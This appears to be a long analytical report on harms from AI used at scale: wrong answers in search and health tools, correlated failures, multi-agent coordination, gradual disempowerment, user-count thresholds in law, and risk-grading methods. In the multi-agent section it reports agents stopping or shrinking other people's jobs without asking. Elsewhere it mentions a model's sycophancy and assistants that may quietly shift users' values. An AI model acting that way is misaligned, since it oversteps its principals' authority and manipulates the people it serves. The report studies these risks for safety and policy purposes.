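The New York Times asked a startup called Oumi to test the AI Overviews that Google puts above its search results. *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026), the newspaper's article as reprinted in The Star, reports that the Overviews answered 85% of 4,326 test questions correctly in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had upgraded the model. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year. At a 9% error rate, that means tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, according to the article.

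Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour, so a 9% error rate would mean about 51 million errors an hour. This estimate assumes that every search produces an overview and that typical searches are as hard as the test. Google objected that the test contains mistakes and does not resemble what people search for. If a fifth of searches produced an overview and 1% of those were wrong (numbers invented for illustration), there would be about 1.1 million errors an hour, which is still a lot but about 45 times fewer. Most such errors also concern things like the year a museum opened and harm nobody.

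Health questions are more serious. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 of them to Google in September 2026 and got an AI overview for 96.4%. Physicians had listed what a good answer to each question should include or avoid. Where the list named a specific false or potentially harmful claim, 22.2% of the overviews contained it. The riskiest questions were also the most likely to get an overview with no sources, at 17.6% compared with 6.4% for the least risky.

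The 22.2% figure covers only questions for which a physician had foreseen a particular mistake, so it is not the share of all health searches that end in a harmful answer. The questions also came from a benchmark and were much longer than an ordinary search. An AI model graded the answers, but Agnoli and colleagues found that it agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another.

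Chatbots also misjudge how urgently people need care. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, tested ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for medical questions that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* calls this the tool's first independent safety evaluation. According to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, the tool underestimated the urgency of 52% of true emergencies and overestimated the urgency of 65% of non-urgent cases. It did well on cases in between. The 960 answers came from only 60 invented patients, each presented in 16 ways, so the effective sample is much smaller than 960.

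The quality of a model's medical advice depends on how well the user describes the symptoms and understands the answer, as well as on what the model knows. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study of 1,298 people in Britain. Models with nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams did not help the participants much, and the researchers concluded that people were better off with online searches or their own judgement. The models in that study are now old, and newer ones may do better.

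Comparing a model's error rate with that of the sources people would otherwise use is more useful than the error rate alone. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that Oumi's test does not show whether people would have found better answers in ordinary search results. If people asked a chatbot a billion health questions a year and it got 5% wrong, while the websites they would otherwise have read got 8% wrong, the chatbot would give 50 million wrong answers, but that would be 30 million fewer than people would have got from the websites. If the chatbot got 10% wrong, it would give 100 million wrong answers, 20 million more than the websites.

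### The same mistake a thousand times

The harms described so far would be just as bad if each user had a separate model with the same failure rate. Sharing one model adds the risk of correlated failure, in which the same fault affects many people at once.

Suppose a thousand hospital pharmacists each have to decide whether a new drug is safe to combine with a common one. If they decide independently, each has a 1% chance of being wrong. If they all follow the same model, and it gives everyone the same answer with a 1% chance of error, there is a 1% chance that all of them are wrong.

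| | Independent decisions | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of pharmacists who are wrong | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that nobody is wrong | 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance that at least 20 are wrong | 0.3% | 1% |
| Chance that all 1,000 are wrong | Effectively zero | 1% |

The average is the same, so a risk grade based on the expected number of errors would treat the two worlds alike. What changes is the spread. If n people each have a probability p of being wrong and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the standard deviation of the number who are wrong is

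√( n p (1 − p) [1 + (n − 1) ρ] )

The spread for the pharmacists is about 3 when ρ is 0 and about 100 when ρ is 1. Even a correlation of 0.1 gives a spread of about 32, ten times that of independent decisions.

Real users of one model fall somewhere in between. Google's system may write a new overview each time someone submits the same query, so two people who ask the same thing seconds apart can get different answers, one right and one wrong. Users can also ignore the overview.

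Correlated errors do the most damage when people rely on each other to catch mistakes. If a pharmacist and a doctor check a prescription independently, and each misses a given danger 1% of the time, both will miss it once in 10,000 cases. If both instead trust the same model, and the model misses the danger 1% of the time, both will miss it once in 100. The same problem arises in functional safety when one power cut stops a vessel's cooling and disables its relief valve.

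Correlation between errors also matters when harm grows faster than the number of errors. A health service can probably treat ten poisonings in a week, but not a thousand in one city. A thousand deaths from one wrong answer might count as a single accident on an F-N curve, and perhaps as a single incident under OpenAI's governance framework, even though each victim was harmed separately.

However, an error that turns up in a thousand hospitals is easier to notice than a thousand different errors, and the developer can correct it everywhere at once. OpenAI replaced its sycophantic model in five days, which is faster than anyone could retrain a thousand flattering advisers. A shared model might also be more accurate than the people it replaces. If it were wrong 0.1% of the time, the pharmacists would make one mistake on average instead of ten, and most patients would probably accept a small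 chance of a widespread error in return.

A model that many people use is also a convenient target for manipulation. The journalist Thomas Germain published a blog post that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, based on a made-up championship. The Star reports that Google's AI named him as the best a day later. Google replied that most such examples involve searches that people would not normally make. A similar post about a medicine would be more serious, because one false page could mislead everyone who asked about it.

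### Fewer ideas and a push in one direction

A shared model can also make people more alike even when it makes no mistakes. Suppose 30 students each choose an essay topic at random from 200 possibilities. On average, they will choose about 28 different topics. If half of them instead ask the same chatbot and it suggests the same topic to each, the class will choose about 15. Each essay may be better than the student would have written alone, but a similar loss of variety in research or politics could do more harm than it does in a classroom.

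Google's AI overviews show why this narrowing is hard to measure. Agnoli and colleagues found that overviews with sources cited 8.5 on average, more than the three to five results that people using ordinary search usually look at. But people who see an overview are less likely to click on any link, so a reader who once compared three websites may now read one summary.

Something similar happens with opinions. If 10,000 advisers each nudged their clients' views by one point in a random direction, most of the nudges would cancel out. The average opinion would typically move by about a hundredth of a point, because the movement shrinks with the square root of the number of advisers. A single adviser who served everyone would move it by a full point.

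Kirk and colleagues found that after a month with a warmer model, people were about 5 points out of 100 more inclined to believe that AI really is conscious. A single conversation had no clear effect. The experiment was not designed to persuade anyone of this, which suggests that a popular model's manner could change public opinion on a subject its developers had not thought about.

Having several AI companies limits harm only if their models differ. A study that scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 found that relationship-seeking behavior rose steadily over that period. If competing companies all train on what users like in the moment, a person who switches chatbots may come under much the same influence from the next one.

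### Agents that compete for the same thing

AI agents can interfere with each other even when each one acts sensibly. In an experiment from *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), identical agents had to complete their jobs using one of two services, A or B. An early report listed A's capacity as zero, so the agents avoided it. Then one agent tried A and succeeded, and in some runs the others received a record of that success.

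Nine agents still had jobs to finish. To complete eight of the nine jobs, they had to split up between A and B, but they all had the same instructions and could not see one another's choices. If each had picked A with a probability of 81%, they would have completed 7.29 jobs on average. In some groups, all nine chose A, leaving B idle and finishing fewer jobs than they would have averaged by choosing at random in that proportion, even though each agent had used the new evidence reasonably.

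*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents, each working for a different person, with a single coordinator that served everyone. It tested five leading models in four settings: researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers trying to merge code before a deadline, patients booking into a full clinic, and friends sharing a food order or a booking. In all four settings, the teams got worse results overall.

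The gap was widest for the computing budget. With Claude Opus 5, the teams achieved 30% of the best possible result and the coordinator 64%. When the agents couldn't message each other, they achieved 7%. Larger teams did worse partly because fewer agents did anything. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models often stopped or shrank other people's jobs without asking. This usually went with a better total result, but it would annoy the person whose job was stopped.

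The agents in the clinic often failed for reasons other than a lack of information. Among patients whose details arrived over several calls, Opus 5's team failed to book some by their deadlines, but in 80% of those cases at least one agent had learned everything relevant by the end. The team often booked a later day to avoid moving someone's routine appointment, even though the patient needed to be seen at once.

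Most of these failures had simple fixes. Opus 5's success in the clinic rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the coordinator's 84.3%, when it was told to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from relatives and finish the booking before ending the call. A team leader helped with the computing budget. But each setting needed its own fix, and real agents may belong to rival companies with no common leader.

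The pharmacists were in danger because they all relied on one model, but the clinic did better when one agent served everybody. A coordinator can see all the requests and settle conflicts between them, but its mistakes also affect everyone. So the danger of sharing a system depends a lot on whether people need several independent judgements or need someone to divide up a scarce resource.

The companies' capability tests would reveal little of this if they tested one agent at a time. Paliskara and colleagues deliberately chose requests that a single agent could handle, so the poor results came from the group.

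### How small harms could add up to a loss of influence

Some researchers think many modest harms could together produce a catastrophe. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two routes to human extinction or permanent decline. On the decisive route, an extremely powerful AI causes an abrupt disaster. On the accumulative route, smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption weaken institutions until they collapse under a shock that a healthy society would survive.

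Whether harms accumulate in this way depends on how fast society repairs them. Suppose AI does 10 units of damage to public trust each year, and society repairs a fifth of the existing damage annually. The damage then levels off at 50 units, where each year's repairs equal the new damage. If the damage weakens the courts, newspapers and regulators that do the repairing, so that they repair only a tenth a year, it levels off at 100. If repair keeps getting weaker as damage grows, the damage may never level off. Kasirzadeh's argument depends on something like this last case, because steady harm with a steady rate of repair would leave society worse off but would not make it collapse.

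*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence without any collapse. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. Labour receives about 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Workers can strike, and a government that depends on their taxes has to give them some attention.

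If AI did most of the work, companies and states would depend less on people. Companies that insisted on human decisions would lose to competitors that did not, wages would shrink, and people would have less to spend. A state funded by AI companies' profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies could also use their wealth to influence laws that might otherwise restrain them. All of this could happen without any AI system seeking power. People might end up comfortable but irrelevant in a booming economy, or unable to afford land and energy that AI systems used more profitably.

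The mass replacement of intellectual workers does not fit neatly below the capability thresholds. A model that could replace people in nearly all intellectual work could probably also replace Anthropic's research staff, which would cross one of that company's thresholds. But the safeguards that followed would address the dangers of automated AI research and would not restore the bargaining power of other workers, such as accountants.

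Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, suggest how the process might start earlier. People who work with AI assistants may outcompete people who work alone. If the assistants quietly replace their users' values with others, the economy and culture would increasingly reflect those new values, even with a human nominally in charge of every decision. Their study shows that some conversations could have this effect on individuals. They infer the effect on society as a whole from an argument about incentives, and nobody has measured it.

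Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that both accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse. In Jedlička's view, they describe a society sliding into disaster without meaningful opposition, but real people notice what is happening to them, argue about it and organise. Technologies have often changed course because people fought over them.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that noticing the process may not be enough to stop it, because pressure on one part of society spreads to the others. Voters who wanted to protect wages, for example, would need a government that still depended on them more than on AI companies.

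The sycophancy incident gives Jedlička some support, because users complained and OpenAI reversed the change within days. But those users could see the flattery in their own conversations. People would not all notice a slow fall in workers' share of income at once, and they would have no previous version to restore. Jedlička's alternative is not very comforting either, since it includes the possibility that fear of advanced AI will cause serious social conflict before the technology arrives. The disagreement is about whether people would correct the harm faster than it weakened their ability to do so. Public statistics already include some of the evidence needed to settle it, such as labour's share of GDP.

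### Benefits and other rules

Benefits also grow with the number of users. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial of Flourish, an app designed to improve well-being, at several institutions. People who had the app gained in positive feelings and sense of belonging relative to those who did not. The result may not carry over to general chatbots, which were not designed for this purpose, and Østergaard is unimpressed by the trials of AI therapy so far. Still, if a model does the average user more good than harm, a larger user base increases both the total benefit and the total harm, and leaves more people better off.

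A grade that counted users and harms but ignored benefits would tend to rank the most popular and useful models as the most dangerous. Still, a model's benefits do not excuse harm that a company could easily prevent. If a model prevents 20,000 injuries a year and causes 10,000, an easy fix that would avoid 5,000 of the injuries it causes is still worth making. As with the brake software, the fix is worth more when more people use the model.

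Rules outside the tiers already cover some of these harms. OpenAI's release checks, for example, now cover sycophancy. An injured user may also have a claim under product liability law, although courts may take years to decide how far that law applies to a chatbot's advice. Østergaard thinks it is too risky to let companies decide whether their own products are safe enough, and wants central regulation (Aarhus University).

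### Which harms the tiers cover

The table sorts the harms by the strongest protection that applies to them in the three companies' frameworks or elsewhere.

| Protection | Harm | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No tier | Wrong answers in everyday use | Each error usually has one victim, and the company can correct the model |
| No tier | The same mistake by many people who rely on one model | The tiers measure what a model can do, not how many people follow its advice |
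| No tier | Narrowing of ideas | No single answer does any harm |
| No tier | Agents that crowd or obstruct each other | The harm appears only in groups |
| No tier | Gradual loss of economic and political influence | The thresholds for AI research cover at most one of the causes |
| Partly covered | Persuasion across a population | Google's manipulation level requires a substantial effect on individuals |
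| Partly covered | Delusions that a model reinforces | Google's level might apply if a model did this systematically in high-stakes settings |
| Partly covered | Heavy reliance on agents with access to sensitive assets | Anthropic's threshold also requires some capacity for autonomy and deception |
| Covered elsewhere | Sycophancy | OpenAI can block a release because of it |
| Covered elsewhere | Bad answers to people at risk of suicide | OpenAI tests for them before release |
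| Covered elsewhere | Emotional dependence | OpenAI monitors signs of it among ChatGPT users |

OpenAI adopted the protections in the last three rows voluntarily, and a competitor with as many users could choose not to adopt them.

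## Laws that apply according to the number of users

Some laws impose duties on an AI service once enough people use it. In August 2026, ChatGPT came under the strictest part of a European law because of how many people use its search function, regardless of its scores on capability tests.

### ChatGPT and the 45 million threshold

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online services such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. Its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission put ChatGPT in this group as a "very large online search engine" (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT search (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very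 Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*), about three and a half times the threshold.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), an active user of a search engine is someone who has entered a query and seen results from its index. Companies average the number of monthly active users over six months. A person who searches once a month counts as much as one who searches all day, so the count measures deployment scale but not exposure.

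The figure of 159.1 million also leaves out much of what people do with ChatGPT. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out that search users are only part of its user base, because the chat function often answers without searching the web. The Commission calls ChatGPT a hybrid service, but its decision does not appear to separate the search and chat functions. It is still unclear whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately.

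The distinction could matter to a parent who asks ChatGPT about the dose of a child's medicine. If ChatGPT looks up the answer online, any mistake comes from the designated search engine, but if it answers from its training, the mistake comes from a chat function whose legal status is unclear. The parent may not notice the difference. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a possible solution, because OpenAI must also assess risks from systems related to its search engine, which may include the chat function.

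OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. It must assess and reduce the systemic risks of its service, submit to independent audits and publish a register of its advertisements. The risks include harm to minors, elections and users' physical and mental well-being, so the assessment could cover reinforced delusions and bad health advice, which fit poorly or not at all into the companies' capability tiers. But the DSA sets no maximum number of wrong answers. OpenAI first judges what is acceptable, and the auditors and the Commission can then challenge that judgement.

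Researchers vetted by regulators will be able to request OpenAI's data to study these risks. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the organisation AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. A similar request to OpenAI might help outsiders check the company's estimates of how many users show signs of suicidal planning.

### Reach in the EU's AI Act

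The strictest part of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", whereas the DSA regulates the services built on such models. Under the Act's definition, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, the risk must be specific to abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also be able to spread at scale and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to, for example, public health, safety or fundamental rights.

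Under Article 51 of the *EU AI Act*, a model receives this classification if it has high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes that it does if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission can also classify a model by decision, on the grounds that it has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to such a model. For that decision it has to consider seven criteria in Annex XIII, which artificialintelligenceact.eu gives in full. Five concern the model itself:

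- its number of parameters
- the quality or size of its training data
- the computing power used to train it
- its types of input and output
- its results on tests of ability, including its autonomy and the tools it can use

The annex's other two criteria concern the model's users. The first is whether the model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach. The Commission must presume that it does if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The second is the number of registered end-users, for which the annex gives no threshold.

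The presumption that applies at 10,000 business customers settles only one of seven criteria, so reaching that number does not automatically make a model a systemic risk. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act calls for an overall assessment. In its guidance on AI agents, the European Commission mentions autonomy and tool use as factors that can be decisive, and both are closer to capability than to reach.

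The words "or an impact equivalent" suggest that the Commission could designate a mediocre model just because it was extremely popular. But the developer could reply that the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to high-impact capabilities, and that wrong medicine doses from a mediocre model don't meet that definition. The Commission does not appear to have designated any model on this basis yet, so the argument remains untested. It also does not seem to have published the list of systemic-risk models that the Act requires it to keep.

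The European Commission's *Article 52*, in a version that includes the amendments of July 2026, sets out the procedure for designating a model as a systemic risk. A developer has two weeks to notify the Commission after its model meets the capability condition, or after learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. After six months, the developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment, but only for new reasons, which might include the model losing most of its users.

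The number of users hardly matters here for the leading developers, because their models almost certainly exceed the computing threshold anyway. It matters more for a small, cheap model that becomes popular.

The annex would count a corner pharmacy and a national chain as one business user each. If 10,000 businesses each served 4,500 customers through the model, it would reach 45 million people. Those customers might not be counted as end-users, because any who registered would have done so with the business rather than the model's developer.

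Developers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, reduce their risks, test them adversarially, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). The Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can restrict access to a model or fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

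### China's rules for AI companions

China's user thresholds are much lower, but they apply to only one kind of service. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes measures that five government agencies issued in April 2026 and that took effect on 15 July. The measures cover services, such as AI girlfriends, that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service bots, work assistants and educational tools that do not provide such interaction.

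The provider of an AI companion must send the provincial internet regulator a safety assessment when any of the following happens:

- it launches the service or adds related features
- new technology changes the service significantly
- the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users
- there is a safety risk that may affect national security or the public interest
- regulators specify another circumstance

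Registered users include people who tried the app once and never came back, while monthly active users are people who still use it. An app that keeps more than a tenth of its registered users active will reach 100,000 active users before it reaches a million registered ones. The active-user threshold therefore means that apps people keep using, which are also the most likely to cause dependence, are assessed sooner.

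According to City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese law firm's translation of the full text, the assessment must cover the number of users, how long they use the service, their ages, and how the provider recognises and helps people in a crisis. Regulators therefore learn about exposure as well as deployment scale.

Many duties apply to every provider, however small. Providers must not flatter users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer. They must step in when someone is clearly about to attempt suicide, and remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use. When a service reaches 100,000 active users, the only added duty is to assess it again at a larger scale. The measures don't clearly require another assessment if the service then grows from one million users to 100 million, although the provincial regulator reviews the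 reports every year.

The fines are small. A provider that refuses to correct a violation can be fined up to 100,000 yuan, about $15,000, or up to twice that if the violation harmed someone's life or health. Losing the right to register new users, or having to close the service, would usually cost a company far more.

Zhang (2026), in *从“功能漂移”到“成本倒逼”*, questions whether the boundary should depend on the type of service, since general chatbots such as ChatGPT can also cause emotional dependence. Kirk and colleagues' findings on emotional attachment support this objection. A work assistant with 50 million users could have more emotionally dependent users than all the small companion apps combined. Its provider could still argue that the assistant offers no continuing emotional interaction, so there is nothing to assess under these measures.

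### Britain's combination of users and features

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 sorts the largest online services into categories with extra duties. The government set the thresholds in 2025, using the average number of monthly active British users over six months. A general search engine with more than seven million users falls into Category 2A, and its provider must publish transparency reports and act against fraudulent advertisements. Ofcom, the regulator, said in 2024 that an AI tool that searches several websites can count as a search service.

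Category 1 has the strictest rules and covers services on which people share content with one another. A service that recommends content falls into this category if it has more than 34 million British users. The threshold drops to seven million if people can also forward or share other users' posts, because one harmful post can spread much further on such a service.

### Revenue and computing power in the United States

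The two best-known American state laws on frontier AI use revenue thresholds rather than user numbers. California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's figure. Those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year have extra duties, including publishing a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also uses a $500 million revenue threshold. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

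A revenue threshold spares small companies the cost of compliance, which is probably its main purpose, but it can be a very inaccurate measure of use. At $20 a month, a chatbot needs only about 2.1 million subscribers to bring in $500 million a year. A free chatbot that earned $3 a year per user from advertising could have 160 million users and still be below that threshold. A retailer with billions in sales would exceed it even if only its own staff used its model.

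Revenue can reflect use that a count of accounts misses, because businesses that build a model into their own products usually pay the developer according to how much they use it. If a pharmacy chain's chatbot becomes popular, the developer's revenue rises, but the chain still counts as one business user. As prices fall, however, the same revenue represents more use. If the price of an answer drops by 90%, $500 million pays for ten times as many answers.

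Computing power is an even weaker guide to how much a model is used, because it measures training, which mostly happens before anyone uses the model. It is a proxy for capability. SB 53 is also mainly about catastrophes, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. This definition resembles the one in OpenAI's governance framework and leaves out scattered wrong doses for the same reason.

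| Law | What it counts | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Average monthly active users in the EU | 45 million | Risk assessments, measures to reduce the risks, audits and data access for researchers |
| EU AI Act, designation by decision | Registered business users and end-users, beside five criteria about the model | 10,000 business users for a presumption of high market impact, no figure for end-users | Possible designation, then evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports and security |
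| China's measures on AI companions | Registered users or monthly active users | 1 million or 100,000 | A new safety assessment for the provincial regulator |
| UK Online Safety Act, search engines | Average monthly active users in the UK | More than 7 million | Transparency reports and action against fraudulent advertisements |
| California's SB 53, large developers | Training calculations and yearly revenue | More than 10²⁶ and more than $500 million | A published safety framework and incident reports within 15 days |

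### Cliffs at the threshold

A search engine with 44.9 million monthly users in the EU is exempt from duties that apply to one with 45 million, although the risks are practically the same. This gives a company near the threshold a reason to stop growing or to choose a counting method that keeps its total below 45 million.

These laws limit the effect of crossing a user threshold. The DSA has basic rules for smaller services too, and it uses a six-month average, so one busy month is not enough to push a service over the threshold. In China, a provider that crosses the threshold only has to carry out another assessment. When the Commission designates a model by decision under the AI Act, it weighs seven criteria together. This almost entirely avoids a sharp cutoff, but developers can't easily predict the result.

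A law that applies according to the number of users can also put stricter rules on the safer of two services. In an invented example, one chatbot has 46 million users and seriously injures one in a million of them each year, while another has 40 million users and seriously injures ten in a million. Only the first has enough users to fall under the strict rules, although it causes 46 serious injuries a year and the second causes 400.

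The DSA and the Chinese measures mostly use the number of users to decide who has to investigate, so that flaw is less serious than it would be if the number determined how dangerous a service was supposed to be. Regulators can find out how many people use a chatbot long before anyone knows how often it injures them, which makes the number a reasonable basis for deciding where to look. The second chatbot shows that a threshold of 45 million may be too high.

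### Split services and uncounted users

If a law counts the users of each service separately, a company could stay below the threshold by dividing one large service into several smaller ones. A model's users can also be spread across several services without any attempt at evasion. For example, ten companies might each run a search chatbot with ten million EU users, all based on the same model. None would come near the threshold of 45 million, but a fault in the model could reach up to 100 million people at once.

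China's measures have a similar gap. A developer whose model powered ten companion apps with 90,000 active users each would reach 900,000 people, yet none of the apps would meet the active-user threshold. Each app would still have needed an assessment at launch. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, Dong and Wang (2026) criticise the measures for not making clear which companies they regulate, and want separate duties for direct and indirect providers.

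The AI Act handles this better because it applies to the model, however many products contain it. SB 53 similarly counts the revenue of a company's affiliates together with its own. But the AI Act's user criteria depend on registration, and people who download a model's weights and run them on their own computers need not register with anyone and may bring in no revenue. For models with downloadable weights, the amount of computation used in training and tests of ability are more useful measures.

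### Small services with dangerous uses

Britain has already debated whether the regulation of websites should depend on their number of users. Parliament amended the Online Safety Act so that ministers could put a service into Category 1 because of its features alone, but the thresholds set in 2025 still require millions of users. Suicide-prevention campaigners objected that this left out small forums that encourage people to kill themselves. The government replied that the Act's duties on illegal content apply to services of every size, and that encouraging suicide is illegal.

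Applying laws by number of users works only if the rules for small services are strong enough and are enforced. The AI equivalent of a small service is a specialist biology model with 5,000 users, which would not reach any of the end-user thresholds. The EU could still regulate it if it counted as a general-purpose model, because under Annex XIII the Commission must consider a model's types of input and output, and biological sequences are a listed example.

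## Ways to grade a model by both capability and exposure

An AI company that wanted its grades to reflect exposure could start with the carmakers' method. Applied to a chatbot that answers suicidal users, the method produces a grade that doesn't depend on how many users the chatbot has.

### The ASIL of a chatbot

Suppose the hazardous event is a reply that encourages a suicidal person to harm themselves. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, so applying it means treating the reply as a malfunction, even if the model is behaving as it was trained to. The standard also requires engineers to assess a product without its own safety mechanisms, so the company could not count a filter that catches bad replies toward a lower risk grade.

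The person could die, so the severity is S3. ISO (2018) puts an event in controllability class C3 if fewer than 90% of the people involved could avoid the harm. Someone in a crisis would find it hard to resist such a reply, so C3 seems right. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If share of messages is used as a proxy for share of operating time, the exposure is E2, because the share is well under 1%. The three classes add up to 8, which gives ASIL B. The standard's table, reproduced in *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI* (2024), gives the same grade.

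Other readings of the same facts lead to other grades.

| How the company counts | Classes | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal messages as a share of all messages | S3, E2, C3 | ASIL B |
| Suicidal messages a year from an average user | S3, E1, C3 | ASIL A |
| Suicidal messages from a person in crisis who uses the chatbot daily | S3, E4, C3 | ASIL D |
| Share of messages, if over 99% of people who get a bad reply come to no harm | S3, E2, C1 | No ASIL |

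The second row bases exposure on frequency, and the average user sends less than one suicidal message a year. ISO would probably favour this approach, because a bad reply, like the faulty brakes, does harm only when a particular situation arises. But under the standard, engineers should choose the higher class whenever there is reasonable doubt, which favours ASIL B over ASIL A.

Controllability is the weakest part of the exercise. The standard assumes a driver who is licensed, law-abiding and not tired, but nobody can assume anything similar about a person in crisis. The last row has no grade because it treats controllability as the share of people who escape harm for any reason, including those who would never have acted on the reply.

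The third row has a precedent in vehicle safety. The Federal Transit Administration, the US agency for public transport, notes that encounters with pedestrians and cyclists that are rare for cars can be common for buses. ISO 26262 allows for such differences, rating driving on a building site E1 for a long-haul lorry but E4 for vehicles such as dumper trucks. A company could likewise give ASIL D to a chatbot sold for crisis support and ASIL B to a general assistant built on the same model.

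None of the four rows includes the number of users, so a chatbot with a thousand users and one with a billion are both rated ASIL B. At 25 messages per user a week, the first receives about 12 suicidal messages a week and the second receives 12.5 million. If both mishandle 3 in 10,000 of these, the first gives a bad reply about once in five years and the second gives 195,000 a year.

Another problem for engineers is that these grades can't be added up. Warg and colleagues point out that thousands of pieces of software can inherit an ASIL A grade from a single goal. If each piece caused a dangerous failure once in 10 million hours, a thousand of them would together cause one every 10,000 hours, yet each would still be graded ASIL A. Risks from separate hazards accumulate in the same way. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, observe that ISO 26262 does not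 explicitly require quantifying the whole vehicle's net risk. UL 4600, a newer standard for autonomous vehicles, strongly recommends adding the risks together.

### A budget for each kind of harm

Warg and colleagues propose replacing the grades with a quantitative risk norm, which is a budget of harm. It sets a maximum frequency for each class of consequence, such as light injuries, severe injuries and deaths. It can also cover consequences short of injury, such as dented bodywork or a frightened pedestrian. Designers then sort everything that could go wrong into types of incident and estimate how much each type adds to each class. For every class of consequence j,

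f₁ⱼ + f₂ⱼ + … + fₙⱼ < Lⱼ

where fₖⱼ is how often incidents of type k lead to consequence j, and Lⱼ is the limit. Each type of incident gets its own maximum frequency, which becomes a design requirement. In one of their made-up examples, 70% of slow collisions with pedestrians or cyclists cause light injuries and 30% cause moderate ones. Halving the number of those collisions would free up room in both budgets.

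Warg and colleagues express the limits as deaths and injuries per hour of operation. Like an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), these limits don't cap the total harm across all users, so an AI company would need a second set of limits for that total.

Suppose a chatbot has just two types of dangerous incident. (All the numbers are invented.) The table shows the yearly harm per million users.

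| Incident | Incidents | Serious injuries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong medicine dose | 10 | 3 | 0.1 |
| Emergency that the chatbot calls harmless | 2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Total | 12 | 4 | 0.5 |

The yearly limits are five serious injuries and one death per million users, and 1,000 serious injuries and 100 deaths across the whole population.

| Users | Serious injuries a year | Deaths a year | Limits per user | Limits for the population |
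|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.005 | Met | Met |
| 100 million | 400 | 50 | Met | Met |
| 1 billion | 4,000 | 500 | Met | Exceeded |

Dividing the population limit by the harm per user gives the largest number of users the model can have at its present failure rates. That number is 250 million for serious injuries and 200 million for deaths, so the company has to make the chatbot safer before it passes 200 million users. To serve a billion people, the company would have to cut deaths per user to a fifth of the present rate.

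The limits per user are still necessary. A chatbot with 10,000 users that killed one of them every year would stay within the population limit of 100 deaths, but its users would face 100 times the permitted risk.

A strict population limit could increase deaths by pushing users from a popular product to more dangerous ones. Suppose the regulator makes the company turn away 800 million of its billion users, and they move to eight rival chatbots with 100 million users each. Each rival causes 0.9 deaths per million users, or 90 a year, which is within both death limits. Total deaths then rise from 500 a year to 820, with 720 from the rivals and 100 from the original chatbot. A better rule would let the limit per user block a release and have the population limit trigger something milder, such as an outside audit and a deadline for improvements.

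### Numbers that nobody can check or agree on

The budget looks more exact than it is, because no test before release could confirm a rate as low as one death per million users a year, or about one per 1.3 billion messages. Developers of self-driving cars have the same difficulty. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) puts the American death rate at about one per 74 million miles, at a time when robotaxi companies were claiming perhaps one to three million miles each. Minor crashes are more common, so evidence about them arrives much sooner. But a forecast based on minor crashes would miss a cluster of severe ones that a defective software update could cause.

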